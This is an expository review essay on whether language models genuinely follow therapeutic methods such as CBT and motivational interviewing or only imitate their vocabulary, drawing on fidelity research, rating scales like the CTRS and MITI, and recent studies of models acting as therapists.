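# Do language models follow a therapeutic method or imitate its vocabulary?

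## What it means to follow a therapeutic method

The better-studied forms of psychotherapy have manuals that set out what the therapist should do, when, for which clients, and why it should help. A therapy described in this way, with its own procedures and reasons for using them, is a method. One of the best known is cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which helps clients examine and test unhelpful thoughts and change what they do. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent text in the style of CBT and other methods. Stade, Stirman and colleagues (2024) noted in *Large language models could change the future of behavioral healthcare* that people were already using them for something close to therapy. It is hard to tell from a single reply whether the models are carrying out a method or only reproducing its phrasing.

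*Action, Dialogue & Discovery*, a lecture on CBT technique (Padesky, 2019), gives the example of a client who says, "I looked so weird at the party." One therapist might answer, "That sounds like an automatic thought, and there may be some mind reading in it. A more balanced thought would be that most people were busy with their own evening." Another might ask, "How do you know you looked weird? Did anybody say anything?"

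Both answers sound like CBT, and the one about mind reading uses more of its vocabulary, but the therapist doesn't yet know anything about the party. CBT therapists help a client examine a belief through Socratic dialogue, which Padesky divides into four stages. The therapist asks for information, listens with empathy, summarises what has come up (preferably in writing and in the client's exact words), and only then asks the client how all this fits with the original belief. A therapist who supplies the balanced thought straight away has skipped these stages and done the client's share of the work. Padesky has argued since 1993 that therapists should use the questions to guide discovery, not to change the client's mind.

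Whether a reply follows the method depends on what the client has already said and done. Asking how the client knows, for example, is not always correct. If the client had just spent ten minutes describing who was there and what they said, the question would suggest that the therapist had not been listening, and the therapist should summarize instead. Counting CBT terms therefore cannot show whether a reply follows the method.

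### CBT, motivational interviewing and prolonged exposure

CBT starts from the premise that feelings and behaviour follow from how a person interprets an event, often automatically, rather than directly from the event. In the protocol of *The Ghent Psychotherapy Study (GPS)*, a trial of treatments for depression, each session opens with an agenda, turns to the thoughts that may be feeding the client's problem, and usually produces a plan for the coming week. The main procedure for working on thoughts is cognitive restructuring. Berwian, Hitchock and colleagues (2025), in *Using computational models of learning to advance cognitive behavioral therapy*, divide it into four steps: identify the automatic thought, work out how it distorts the situation, challenge the distortion by listing evidence on both sides, and rebut the thought, for instance by having the client defend a new interpretation.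 Their example is a client who has made a mistake at work and expects the boss to fire them. A previous boss did punish mistakes, but the current one has given good feedback, offered a promotion three months ago, and did not fire a colleague who reported an error. After listing this evidence, the client can reach the alternative thought that the boss may ask for a correction but will not fire them. The therapist asks guiding questions and lets the client draw the conclusion, because the aim is to bring out the client's own assumptions and compare them with the client's experience.

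Motivational interviewing (MI) draws out the client's own reasons for change. It assumes that people facing an important decision are ambivalent, so when they lean towards one option, the other starts to look better. *Can Outcomes of a Chat-Based Suicide Prevention Helpline Be Improved* describes a procedure in which the counsellor first engages the client and agrees on a focus without applying pressure, then draws out the client's reasons for change and helps with a plan. Throughout, the counsellor listens for change talk, which favours a particular change, and sustain talk, which defends the status quo. *Use of the Dynamic Systems Development Method to Inform Technology-Assisted Motivational Interviewing* summarises the current theory that more change talk and less sustain talk make a later change in behaviour more likely. The counsellor's response therefore depends on what the client says.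 When the client speaks in favour of change, the counsellor encourages them and asks them to elaborate. When the client resists, *Mindful Climate Action* describes the counsellor gently steering back to the client's own motivation. If a smoker said, "I know I should quit, but it's the only thing that calms me down," an MI counsellor would probably reflect both halves of the statement and ask what lies behind the "should". Listing the health benefits of quitting would be accurate but would invite the smoker to argue against quitting.

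Prolonged exposure is a treatment for post-traumatic stress in which the client returns to a distressing event in imagination, recounts it aloud while the distress rises, and afterwards discusses what came up with the therapist. Exposure therapy in general, as Berwian and colleagues explain, is based on the idea that avoidance maintains fear, because someone who always escapes the feared situation never finds out that the harm they expect rarely comes. Foa and Kozak proposed that the client must actually be afraid during the exercise, since fear is the sign that the memory is open to new information. Craske and colleagues instead emphasize the size of the gap between what the client expects to happen and what does happen, and they advise therapists to remove safety signals that would shrink it. On either account, a therapist who calms the client just as the fear peaks interrupts the treatment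 by helping them escape the fear, though the same kindness would suit almost any other conversation.

The explanations of why these methods work are less well supported than the procedures themselves. Berwian and colleagues cite an early study of people with major depression in which adding cognitive therapy to behavioural therapy brought no advantage, and a recent meta-analysis of internet-delivered CBT in which cognitive restructuring had weaker effects than other components. *The art and science behind socratic questioning and guided discovery* (2023), a review, found little research on Socratic questioning. The existing studies suggested that the technique lowers depression from one session to the next, particularly in patients with a pessimistic bias, but none had examined improvement at the end of therapy. For MI, *Mechanisms of Motivational Interviewing for Antiretroviral Medication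 Adherence in People with HIV* reports a meta-analysis in which methods consistent with MI were associated with much more change talk, as the theory predicts, but also with more sustain talk, which the theory does not predict. The amount of change talk did not predict behaviour, but its share of all change and sustain talk did. Advising, confronting and directing were associated with more sustain talk but not with more change talk. For exposure, Foa and Kozak also thought that distress had to fall within the session for the treatment to work, but researchers have since dropped that requirement for lack of evidence. A therapist can therefore follow a method closely even if the accepted account of why it works is partly wrong. Whether a therapist follows a method depends on what the therapist does, not on whether the client gets better.

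### Adherence, competence and differentiation

A trial of CBT shows little about CBT if the therapists were doing something else, so researchers had to distinguish the method from its label long before anyone asked a large language model to act as a therapist. In *Treatment integrity in psychotherapy research*, Perepletchikova, Treat and Kazdin (2007) define treatment integrity, also called fidelity, as the degree to which therapists deliver an intervention as intended. Waltz, Addis and colleagues had urged in *Testing the Integrity of a Psychotherapy Protocol* (1993) that trials check both whether therapists followed the manual and whether they performed the therapy competently.

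Fairburn and Cooper (2011), in *Therapist competence, therapy quality, and therapist training*, explain the terms with parallels from surgery. Adherence is whether the therapist used the right procedures, as a surgeon might choose the right operation. Competence is how well the therapist carried them out, as a surgeon might operate skilfully or clumsily. Differentiation is whether the treatment stayed distinct from others, without extraneous or forbidden elements, though Fairburn and Cooper accept that it can count as part of adherence. Trials that compare two therapies depend on differentiation, because researchers can't tell which treatment works if the two overlap too much.

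In the example of the client at the party, a therapist who asks what other people said is adhering to CBT at that point. If the therapist asks in the tone of a cross-examination, or focuses on details irrelevant to the belief, adherence is intact but competence is poor. If the therapist then interprets the remark as a sign of an unresolved conflict with a parent, differentiation suffers, even if the interpretation is perceptive.

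The distinction between adherence and competence is useful for language models, because a model may be able to produce every procedure in the manual on request and still use it at the wrong point. Fairburn and Cooper would drop the distinction in routine practice. They argue that high adherence is of little interest when it amounts to "doing the right things badly", and that a clinic wants to know only whether the treatment was good enough to work. They also warn that the common rating scales for CBT capture its general style more than any specific form of it, so a system that is good at style could score well on them.

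Following a manual can also conflict with adapting to the person. Boswell, Constantino and colleagues (2024), in *Responding to Key Process Markers as a Focus of Psychotherapy Training*, point out that closer adherence to a protocol tends not to be associated with better outcomes, that the link between competence and outcome is small and inconsistent, and that rigid adherence can do harm. They would rather train therapists in responsiveness, which *Training students to become responsive therapists* defines as "behavior that is affected by emerging context". Boswell and colleagues express this as if-then rules. If the client withdraws or turns hostile, the therapist invites the client to discuss what has gone wrong between them. If motivation drops, the therapist may switch to motivational interviewing for a while.

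Some of those rules take the therapist outside the original method, so responsiveness can conflict with adherence. But methods also contain if-then rules. MI prescribes one response to change talk and another to sustain talk. In CBT, the therapist asks for evidence before asking for a conclusion. Functional adherence means choosing interventions according to the client's state in the way the method prescribes, whatever words the therapist uses. In surface imitation, the method's typical phrases and formats appear without that dependence on the client. Human therapists are capable of surface imitation too. Padesky cites research that found Socratic questioning to be one of the hardest CBT skills for therapists to learn.

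### Where a language model's replies come from

In pretraining, developers train a language model on a very large body of text to predict the words that come next. In preference training, people, or another model standing in for them, compare alternative replies to the same message, and the developer adjusts the model to make the preferred kind of reply more likely. Whoever runs a particular service can then write a system prompt, which is text placed before the conversation, such as an instruction to act as a CBT therapist. The prompt doesn't change the trained model, which computes each reply from the prompt and the conversation together.

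Each stage gives some reason to expect surface imitation. Stade and colleagues think that training data probably contain few therapy transcripts because of privacy and ethical constraints. Textbooks, worksheets and self-help articles that describe therapy are much easier to find. A model trained on them could learn what a thought record looks like without many examples of therapists deciding when to use one. If raters judge replies one at a time during preference training, they may well prefer a reply that comforts and advises at once to one that asks a single question and waits, so the model may learn to answer that way. A model's default style is how it answers a distressed person when nobody has given it a method. A system prompt has to work against that style, whatever it is.

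The models may still do more than imitate. Textbooks also explain when and why to use a procedure, and a model that has learned to predict such text may have learned the conditions along with the phrases. In 2024, Stade and colleagues wrote that a model could generate an alternative belief in the style of CBT, but that it remained to be seen whether it could conduct the turn-by-turn Socratic questioning that ought to produce a change in thinking. Models have become far more capable since then, and only observing what they do in conversation can answer the question.

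Much of that observation uses simulated clients, which are language models playing the person in therapy, instead of human clients. The idea predates language models. In 1972 the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby wrote PARRY, a program that imitated a person with paranoid schizophrenia. *A Survey of Large Language Models in Psychotherapy* (Na, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a modern example by Chen and colleagues, in which a chatbot playing the patient had its own symptoms, emotions, style of speech and forms of resistance. Simulated clients put nobody at risk, and an experimenter can present the same problem to many therapists or change one feature of the client and hold the rest fixed. But the results depend on how realistic the simulation is. A simulated client that felt better after any kind remark would make every therapist look skilful.

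An automated judge is a language model that scores a transcript against a rubric, a written set of criteria. Na and colleagues cover several systems that do this kind of work for motivational interviewing (MI). One, by Hoang and colleagues, detects whether a client is moving towards change or away from it, and another, by Cohen and colleagues, assigns overall MI scores to sessions. Automated judges can assess far more sessions than clinicians have time for. But a judge that gives credit for CBT vocabulary would consistently score the reply about mind reading higher than the plain question about the party.

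### Three meanings of "genuine"

People who ask whether a model genuinely does CBT can mean different things, and the same evidence won't settle every version of the question.

People who say a model follows a therapeutic method may mean that its words match the method, which is true of surface imitation by definition. Transcripts alone are enough to check this. For CBT, an expert or an automated judge looks in them for agendas, automatic thoughts, requests for evidence and homework.

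People who say a model follows a therapeutic method may mean that its choices depend on the client's state as the method prescribes, which is called functional adherence. One transcript cannot establish this, because the model might have given the same suitable reply to any other client. Establishing it requires comparing what the model does when the client has given evidence and when they have not, when a smoker argues for quitting and when the same smoker argues against it, or when a trauma client's fear is rising and when the exposure is over.

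Or they may mean that the model represents the method internally and that this representation causes its choices. Behaviour alone cannot show whether this is true. Researchers would have to find a pattern of activity inside the model that corresponds to, say, the rule about gathering evidence first, then alter that pattern and see whether the replies change accordingly. The reasoning that some models write out before they reply is weaker evidence, since a model can state a plan and then produce a reply that does not depend on it.

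Functional adherence is the most useful of these. Clients would notice it, because they see the model's choices but not its internal states. It is also the standard that fidelity research applies to human therapists. Waltz and colleagues wanted to know what therapists did in sessions, and didn't require evidence that a therapist's brain was representing the manual. Functional adherence can also be partial, since a model might follow the if-then rules of motivational interviewing but break those of prolonged exposure.

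ELIZA, the earliest chatbot, shows why the dependence has to be of the right kind. Joseph Weizenbaum built it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and described it in a 1966 paper. Its best-known script imitated a Rogerian therapist, who mostly reflects the client's words back without giving direction. The program searched the typed sentence for keywords, swapped words such as "my" and "your", and fitted the pieces into a template. If it found no keyword, it could use a stock phrase that invited the person to go on. A rule of this type could turn the remark about the party into "Why do you think you looked weird?", which is close to what Padesky would ask. Some users believed that ELIZA understood them.

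Repeating a client's words can also be part of a therapeutic method. Padesky tells therapists to be a "humble parrot" and to use only the client's own words in summaries, so that the client doesn't have to interpret a paraphrase and can recognise the ideas as their own. ELIZA repeated the client's words because its rules had little else to work with. It chose its reply templates by keyword, whether or not the client had already answered the question. A language model can base its reply on the whole conversation, so it can at least respond to what a therapist following a method would look for.

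## How therapy researchers measure fidelity

*A systematic review of methods for assessing competence in cognitive–behavioural therapy* (Muse and McManus, 2013) sorts these methods by whether they test that a therapist knows CBT, knows how to apply it, can show it in a role-play, or does it with real clients. Multiple-choice tests and essays mostly assess the first two levels. They do seem to measure something that matters. In a conference presentation that Muse and McManus cite, therapists who scored higher on a CBT quiz had less depressed patients after treatment (a correlation of −0.38). But a therapist or a language model could pass a quiz on guided discovery and still lecture every client. Researchers have to rate sessions to find out what therapists do in them. The most common instruments are the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS) for CBT and the Motivational Interviewing Treatment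 Integrity code (MITI) for MI.

### The Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale

A rater using the Beck Institute's *Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS)* (2021) follows a whole session and scores the therapist on 11 items, each from 0 (poor) to 6 (excellent), for a maximum of 66. The form divides the items into general therapeutic skills and skills specific to CBT. In *The Structure of Competence*, Goldberg, Baldwin and colleagues (2020) analysed 1,264 rated sessions by 413 therapists in community clinics and found a slightly different grouping, with three sets of items whose scores tended to rise and fall together from one session to the next.

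Four items concern the structure of the session:

- Agenda: whether therapist and client agree on specific problems that fit the available time, set priorities and then keep to them.
- Feedback: whether the therapist checks how the client is reacting and whether the client has understood.
- Pacing: whether the therapist uses the time well for this client.
- Homework: whether the therapist reviews the last assignment and sets a new one. Standard CBT homework that is generally relevant earns a 4, and homework tailored to the client earns a 6.

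Three items concern the relationship:

- Understanding: whether the therapist grasps what the client says and implies.
- Interpersonal effectiveness: warmth, confidence, genuineness and professionalism.
- Collaboration: whether the two work as a team on a problem that both consider important.

The remaining four concern CBT itself:

- Guided discovery: whether the therapist helps clients reach their own conclusions instead of debating or lecturing.
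- Focusing on key cognitions or behaviours: whether the therapist draws out specific thoughts and picks the ones central to the problem.
- Strategy for change: whether the chosen techniques suit the problem and fit together.
- Application of techniques: whether the therapist carries them out skilfully.

The *Cognitive Therapy Scale Rating Manual* (Young and Beck, 1980) gives an example of a technique done well. A client says that he can't concentrate on anything anymore. The therapist asks how he could test that, hands him a newspaper article and has him write down how far he expects to get. He predicts one paragraph and reads all eight. The therapist doesn't assume that the belief is false, because sometimes the client is right. The manual also describes a common fault, "clairvoyance", in which the therapist volunteers an automatic thought that the client hasn't mentioned. The reply about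 mind reading at the party comes close to this, since the client had said nothing about what other people were thinking.

The last two CBT items are the most useful for distinguishing functional adherence from surface imitation. When scoring the strategy for change, the rater considers only whether the techniques suit the client's problem and follow from a sensible account of it. The score for applying the techniques is supposed to depend only on skill, even if the techniques are unsuitable. A therapist who flawlessly guides a client through a thought record when the client needed a different technique should therefore score high on application and low on strategy.

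However, most studies report only the total, and the usual cut-off for competence in clinical trials is 40. A therapist who scored 4 on ten items and 2 on the other, for an unpromising strategy, would total 42 and pass. Still, the cut-off isn't trivial for human therapists. In the sample that Goldberg and colleagues studied, the average was 19.9 before training and 38.8, just short of the cut-off, at a six-month follow-up. The rise is also evidence that the scale measures something that CBT training changes.

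A CTRS score mixes adherence with competence, since a therapist cannot apply a technique well without applying it at all. The British revision, *Cognitive Therapy Scale* (Blackburn, James and colleagues, 2001), explicitly combines the two by rating each item from 0 for no adherence to 6 for adherence with very high skill. An American revision, *Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale-Revised* (Miller, 2022), breaks the items into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the therapist made a transition from the previous session, and then gives each item 0 to 3 points for presence and skill. Muse and McManus, like Fairburn and Cooper, accept a combined score for routine practice, but they think clinical trials need separate scores for adherence and competence. A middling combined score could mean that a therapist or a model rarely uses CBT procedures, or that it uses them constantly but badly.

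### How far CTRS raters agree

Researchers usually report agreement between raters on the CTRS as an intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between sessions rather than between raters. A value of 1 means perfect agreement. Vallis and colleagues obtained 0.59 in *The Cognitive Therapy Scale* (1986), so about two-fifths of the variation came from how the sessions were rated rather than from differences between them.

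Later results are mixed. In *Relationships Among Patients' Interpersonal Behaviors in Sessions, Therapist Competence*, agreement on a 14-item German version ranged from 0.51 to 0.74, depending on which session of the treatment was rated. According to *Relationships between clinician-level attributes and fidelity-consistent and fidelity-inconsistent modifications*, training consultants in the Beck Initiative, a large US training programme, reached an agreement of 0.61 on 15 sessions that they all rated, though they agreed in 93% of cases on whether a session scored at least 40. Goldberg and colleagues cite 0.84 for a larger set of ratings from the same programme. Before they could start, the programme's raters had to come within one point of a reference score on every item for five recordings in a row, and afterwards they met regularly to compare scores. High agreement is evidently possible,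 but it takes a lot of work by doctoral-level experts.

Raters disagree partly about particular things the therapist did. In *Revisiting How We Assess Therapist Competence in Cognitive Therapy*, Schmidt, Strunk and colleagues (2018) had experts judge specific behaviours in sessions by six therapists. Those who departed from the consensus on these behaviours also gave more discrepant competence ratings. Young and Beck blame two other habits. Some raters ignore the written descriptions and use their own idea of what a 4 means. The more serious problem is the halo effect, in which a rater who likes the therapist scores every item high. This should worry anyone who uses the scale on a language model, because fluent, warm prose could easily make raters like the model and score it high on strategy as well as warmth.

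Raters also agree less on some items than on others. Young and Beck name understanding and interpersonal effectiveness as items with poor agreement. *Psychometric Properties of the Norwegian Version*, a study of a related CBT scale, found low agreement on the relationship items too. Across 29 sessions, each scored by two raters, agreement was 0.72 for setting new homework and 0.12 for the therapist's brief summaries of what the client had said. Raters can see that a therapist set homework more easily than they can judge whether a summary captured the client's point.

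### The MITI code for motivational interviewing

The MITI has the narrower purpose of assessing how well a clinician uses MI to encourage one particular change. The coder must know the intended change in advance. *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity Coding Manual 4.2.1* (Moyers, Manuel and Ernst, 2015) recommends that the coder listen to a random 20-minute segment of a session. The coder then scores the segment in two ways.

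For the global ratings, the coder scores four qualities from 1 to 5 based on an overall impression, starting from 3 and moving up or down. Cultivating change talk is how actively the clinician encourages the client's own arguments for the change. Softening sustain talk is how well the clinician avoids dwelling on arguments against it. Partnership is how much the clinician shares power with the client. Empathy is how well the clinician grasps the client's point of view. Moyers and colleagues distinguish empathy from warmth and sympathy.

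The behaviour counts record how often the clinician asks questions and makes two kinds of reflection. A simple reflection returns what the client said with little or no added meaning, and a complex reflection adds substantial meaning or emphasis. When a client complains about his wife's third speeding ticket in three months, "You're furious about this" is simple and "This is the last straw for you" is complex. The coder counts at most one reflection and one question in each uninterrupted stretch of clinician speech, so four questions in a row count as one. The coder also tallies neutral information, persuasion with and without the client's permission, confrontation, and three behaviours that MI encourages: affirming a specific strength of the client, seeking collaboration and emphasising the client's autonomy.

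Moyers and colleagues combine the scores as follows and suggest thresholds for fair and good practice.

| Measure | Calculation | Fair | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical score | (cultivating change talk + softening sustain talk) ÷ 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Relational score | (partnership + empathy) ÷ 2 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Percentage of complex reflections | complex reflections ÷ all reflections | 40% | 50% |
| Reflection-to-question ratio | all reflections ÷ questions | 1 | 2 |
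| MI-adherent behaviour | affirming + seeking collaboration + emphasising autonomy | no threshold | no threshold |
| MI-non-adherent behaviour | confronting + persuading without permission | no threshold | no threshold |

Earlier versions turned the last two rows into a percentage, dividing MI-adherent behaviours by the sum of both kinds. Moyers and colleagues dropped the percentage as misleading, because a clinician who offered one affirmation in 20 minutes and never persuaded or confronted would have scored 100%, the same as one who supported the client throughout. Moyers and colleagues set no threshold for the raw totals because they had no data to base one on. The remaining thresholds rest on expert opinion, although they thought there was enough evidence to keep the ones for complex reflections and the reflection-to-question ratio. *From Persuasion to Partnership*, a 2026 review of MI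 in veterinary practice, still describes the thresholds as expert consensus.

### Two sets of ten reflections

Suppose a client is considering cutting down on drinking. During the 20 minutes, he says that his nine-year-old daughter has started pouring his beer down the sink, that he felt relieved when she did it, and that he went three weeks without a drink last spring. The counsellor asks five questions and offers ten reflections, each in a separate turn. Four reflections are simple, such as "She's been pouring it away." Six are complex, such as "You don't want keeping you sober to become her job." The reflection-to-question ratio is 10 ÷ 5 = 2 and the percentage of complex reflections is 6 ÷ 10 = 60%, both of which count as good.

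A second counsellor hears the same client and also asks five questions and offers ten reflections. Four reflections are simple, such as "It's been hard," and six are complex, such as "Part of you wants things to be different, and part of you isn't sure" and "This goes deeper than people realise." The counsellor never mentions the daughter, the relief or the three weeks, and could have prepared every sentence before the client arrived. The ratio of reflections to questions is again 2, and 60% of the reflections are again complex.

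A strict coder might reject stock reflections that have no connection to the client, because Moyers and colleagues define a reflection as a response that returns something of what the client has just said. They also tell coders to choose "simple" when in doubt. If the coder downgraded two of the six to simple, the percentage would fall to 40%, which is still fair. But most stock reflections are vague enough to be true of nearly anyone who is thinking about a change, and the coding rules don't require a reflection to be accurate. One example of an empathy rating of 2 is a clinician whose reflections often misinterpret the client, which makes sense only if coders count inaccurate reflections as reflections.

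Other behaviour counts are better protected against stock phrases. An affirmation must refer to something specific about the client, so "Way to go!" does not count, and the coder usually stops counting an affirmation after its second or third repetition. The coder can also withhold credit for seeking collaboration when a question such as "What do you think of that?" sounds rote. Reflections have no equivalent rule. This matters because language models are very good at producing reflections. *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (Jha, Shivaprakash and colleagues, 2026) reports 96% complex reflections for models against 39% for a human expert. The percentage doesn't measure whether those reflections fitted the client.

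The global ratings would reveal most of the problem. The second counsellor's empathy rating should be about 2, since the attempts to understand the client are shallow. Cultivating change talk should also be about 2, because the counsellor ignored two openings, the client's relief and his three weeks without drinking. Softening sustain talk might still get a 4, because coders can give a high rating when the client offers no arguments against change, whether or not the counsellor had anything to do with it. The technical score would then be (2 + 4) ÷ 2 = 3, which counts as "fair". If partnership earned a 3, the relational score would be (3 + 2) ÷ 2 = 2.5, well below the threshold of 3.5. Anyone reading only the two reflection measures and the technical score would think the session acceptable.

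Researchers sometimes have only the behaviour counts. *Testing implementation support for evidence-based programs in community settings* reports a trial that used an earlier version of the MITI with five global ratings. Raters agreed so poorly on the global ratings that the researchers left them out and measured quality by behaviour counts alone. This was reasonable, but it removed the part of the instrument that would distinguish the two counsellors.

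A CBT session can have the same fault. A therapist might open with an agenda, answer every troubling thought with "What's the evidence for that?" and end by assigning a thought record, whoever the client is. On the CTRS, the score for understanding should fall to 2 or lower, because the therapist misses what the client conveys indirectly. The score for key cognitions should fall if the therapist treats every thought as equally important, and the score for strategy for change should fall if the rater cannot see why this client needed these techniques. Homework would probably stay at 4, and the pacing score might not fall. The score for application of techniques might not fall either, although Young and Beck want raters to notice when a client is only going through the motions. Both scales can therefore detect surface imitation, but this depends largely on judgements on which raters often disagree.

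The MITI also doesn't record the order of events. The University of New Mexico's addiction research centre, CASAA, explains in *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity (MITI) code 4.2* that a system this short has to omit variables such as the client's change talk. A coder who marks a complex reflection doesn't record what the client said just before it. *Motivational Interviewing Sequential Code for Observing Process Exchanges (MI-SCOPE) Coder's Manual*, by Martin, Moyers and colleagues, describes a longer system that codes client and therapist speech in sequence. Researchers can use this kind of data to calculate how often a clinician responds to change talk by reflecting it, and how often the clinician does the same with sustain talk. The difference between those two rates is much closer to functional adherence than a total of reflections is.

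### Inventories that describe without grading

The CTRS and MITI each assume that the therapist is trying to practise one particular method. Descriptive inventories make no such assumption and record what the therapist did without grading it. The Multitheoretical List of Therapeutic Interventions, or MULTI-60, has 60 items in mostly plain language, grouped under eight headings that include cognitive, behavioural, interpersonal, psychodynamic and person-centred therapy. Raters mark how characteristic each item was of the session. The resulting profile might show that a session of supposed CBT contained a good deal of person-centred listening and hardly any testing of beliefs. *Move by Move* (Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the MULTI-60 measures neither adherence nor competence.

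This kind of inventory is useful for checking differentiation, but it would miss the second counsellor, whose stock reflections would still look like reflective listening. It also describes a whole session rather than single turns. To describe single turns, Baldo and colleagues reduced the list to ten moves. A move is one therapeutic action, classed by its function, and a turn can contain several. For example, the question "What evidence supports that idea?" is classed as challenging if the therapist is using it to test a rigid belief.

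Five licensed psychologists, none of whom had helped design the categories, labelled 868 therapist turns from 19 human sessions. Their average agreement was 0.63 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.71 for inquiry (asking for information) and 0.65 for reflecting or validating what the client had said, but only 0.34 for challenging a belief and 0.19 for supporting the client's motivation to change. These last two moves are central to CBT and MI respectively. A study that finds models challenging clients too rarely, or supporting change too often, is therefore using categories that psychologists have trouble labelling consistently.

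### Whether observers can tell therapies apart

If therapists practise the method they claim to, observers should be able to identify it from the session. DeRubeis, Hollon and colleagues tested this in *Can Psychotherapies for Depression Be Discriminated?* (1982). Raters used a list of therapist behaviours to score recorded sessions of cognitive therapy and of interpersonal therapy, which works on the client's relationships and changes in social role. Their scores distinguished the two treatments, so the treatment manuals had evidently made some difference to what the therapists did.

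*Development and differentiability of three brief interventions for risky alcohol use* compared three interventions containing different amounts of MI. Raters could tell which intervention they were watching from its content and structure, so the researchers could not blind them. The researchers used a checklist for each intervention to calculate what proportion of the prescribed activities the clinician had carried out. But a clinician can complete every activity on a checklist and still conduct the conversation the same way in all three interventions, so the researchers also scored the sessions with the MITI.

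In *Validity of Controlled Clinical Trials of Psychotherapy* (2002), Ablon and Jones found that sessions of interpersonal therapy resembled ideal CBT more closely than ideal interpersonal therapy. They studied recordings from the National Institute of Mental Health's Treatment of Depression Collaborative Research Program, a large American trial that had compared the two treatments. Experts in each therapy created a prototype by describing an ideal session with a standard set of 100 statements about what therapist and client do and how they interact. Raters then described the actual sessions with the same statements, and Ablon and Jones calculated how closely each session matched each prototype. The CBT sessions resembled the CBT prototype, as expected. In both treatments, closeness to the CBT prototype correlated more favourably with outcome than closeness to the interpersonal therapy prototype.

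The two findings are compatible. A list of behaviours chosen to separate two therapies can detect a few reliable differences even if most of the session looks the same, whereas a prototype describes the session as a whole. The CBT prototype may partly reflect features that many good therapists share, such as being active, structured and encouraging, so the later result does not prove that the interpersonal therapists were using thought records. Fairburn and Cooper's warning that CBT scales capture general style would apply here too.

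Even so, the name of a treatment in that trial was a poor guide to which ideal its sessions resembled, although the therapists had manuals, training and supervision. A system prompt that tells a language model to act as an interpersonal therapist also gives it a label, so researchers have to look at the conversation to find out what the client received.

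## Clinicians' ratings and client outcomes

The most favourable evidence for language models as CBT therapists comes from a randomised trial in *Nature Medicine*, *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* (Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 227 participants held live, unscripted text sessions with either a plain language model (GPT-4, Claude, Gemini or Llama 3), one of the same models with the Limbic Layer, or a licensed CBT therapist. The Limbic Layer, made by the company Limbic, is a system that adds clinical reasoning to a general-purpose model. After the sessions, 22 expert clinicians scored the anonymised transcripts on the CTRS.

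The models with the layer scored 43% higher on average than the plain models and also outscored the therapists. Clinicians preferred the layered models to the plain ones 83% of the time on criteria such as structure, clinical rationale and avoidance of harm. The gain was about the same for all four underlying models. Participants gave the AI agents and the human therapists statistically indistinguishable ratings.

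A gain of 43% implies that the plain models had a lot of room for improvement. If the layered models averaged 50, for instance, the plain ones averaged 35, below the usual cut-off of 40 for competence. Claude is as fluent without the layer as with it, so the raters must have been responding to something other than fluency. This eases the worry that fluent, warm prose could earn a model a high CTRS score. But the layered models scored higher on every dimension, from cognitive restructuring to empathy, and either better therapy or the halo effect that Young and Beck warn about would produce that pattern.

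The participants were real people answering in real time, so a stock question could have failed where the raters would see it, and a fixed routine should have failed with at least some participants. The trial is therefore reasonable evidence that the layered models adapted to their clients. It is not a direct test, because nobody gave the same model two versions of one client and compared its responses.

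The comparison with human therapists is weaker than the comparison between models. Emora Health's *AI Outperformed Therapists*, a summary for parents, reports that there were only six therapists. Having to type also deprives therapists, but not language models, of the voice and facial cues they normally use. The result shows that the layered models did better than these six therapists working in an unfamiliar medium.

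Limbic also has a commercial interest in the result. It built the layer, its researchers ran the trial, and one of them, Ross Harper, is the company's chief executive and co-founder, according to City AM's *Nature Medicine Study Shows AI Outperforms Therapists on Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, a reprint of Limbic's press release. Blinding the raters protects the scores from that interest, but it could still have influenced the choice of what to compare. A replication by researchers with no commercial interest would be very useful.

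### Motivational interviewing with fixed client replies

For MI, the largest comparison is the benchmark by Jha and colleagues, in which the models produced far more complex reflections than a human expert did. They tested ten models on 96 handcrafted transcripts about alcohol or tobacco, based on training videos and remembered clients. An addiction psychiatrist had rewritten the therapist's lines to be as faithful to MI as she could make them. They then tested the three best models on 34 transcripts of real sessions with patients who used alcohol, tobacco or other drugs.

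In both sets, the client's words stayed fixed. At each therapist turn, the model received the conversation so far and wrote one reply. The researchers saved that reply for scoring, then continued the conversation with the original therapist's line and the client's next recorded statement, so the model's input never included its own earlier replies.

On the handcrafted transcripts, eight of the ten models reached at least the "fair" threshold on all four main MITI measures, and none of the ten ever confronted the client or persuaded without permission. On the 34 real sessions, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first in 26 and the psychiatrist who had conducted them ranked first in 7, even though the ranking penalised long replies. Two other psychiatrists tried to identify which handcrafted transcripts had a model as the therapist, and were right 56% of the time. They knew that two-thirds of the transcripts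 came from models, so answering "AI" every time would have made them right about 67% of the time.

One of the two people who coded the transcripts was the psychiatrist who had written the human lines in the handcrafted set. Recognising her own work would probably have raised the human scores, so it can't easily explain the models' high ones. The scoring system is a bigger problem. In the real sessions, the psychiatrist's median turn was 7 words, against 27 to 46 for the models. Jha and colleagues concede that the models' lead may be a measurement artefact, because the MITI gives no credit for a well-timed "yeah" but counts a complex reflection towards competence. They also found that most of the models made little use of affirmations, support for the client's autonomy and offers to collaborate, which they regard as the spirit of MI. On the handcrafted transcripts, the psychiatrist used more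 of these than any model.

An excerpt from one of the real sessions shows what fixed replies leave out. A man describes how his father used to drink undiluted spirits in the morning. The psychiatrist asks, "You didn't want to do that yourself?" The man says no, he neither smoked nor drank until he had finished his degree, and he was more into sports, and the psychiatrist says, "Okay."

Where the psychiatrist asked the question, Gemini wrote a reflection about how disturbing the sight must have been and how it had crossed a line for the man. His next words in the transcript are still "No" and the remark about sports, which answer the psychiatrist's question. Gemini then reflected that he had made a very conscious choice to go in a different direction from his father. This is good MI and would score better than "Okay," but it depends on a fact that the psychiatrist's question brought out. In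 a live conversation with Gemini, the man might have kept talking about his father's drinking and never mentioned that he had once stayed away from alcohol.

An MI intervention works if it moves what the client says next towards change. In this design, the client's next statement was recorded before the model replied, so the reply couldn't affect it, even if it would have irritated the man. Mistakes can't accumulate either, because the expert's line replaces the model's before the next turn. In the same excerpt, three consecutive replies from the open-weight model Gemma mention the man's anger and helplessness. A client talking to Gemma would have heard nearly the same reflection three times in a row. But Gemma's earlier replies weren't included in its input, and it might not have repeated itself if they had been.

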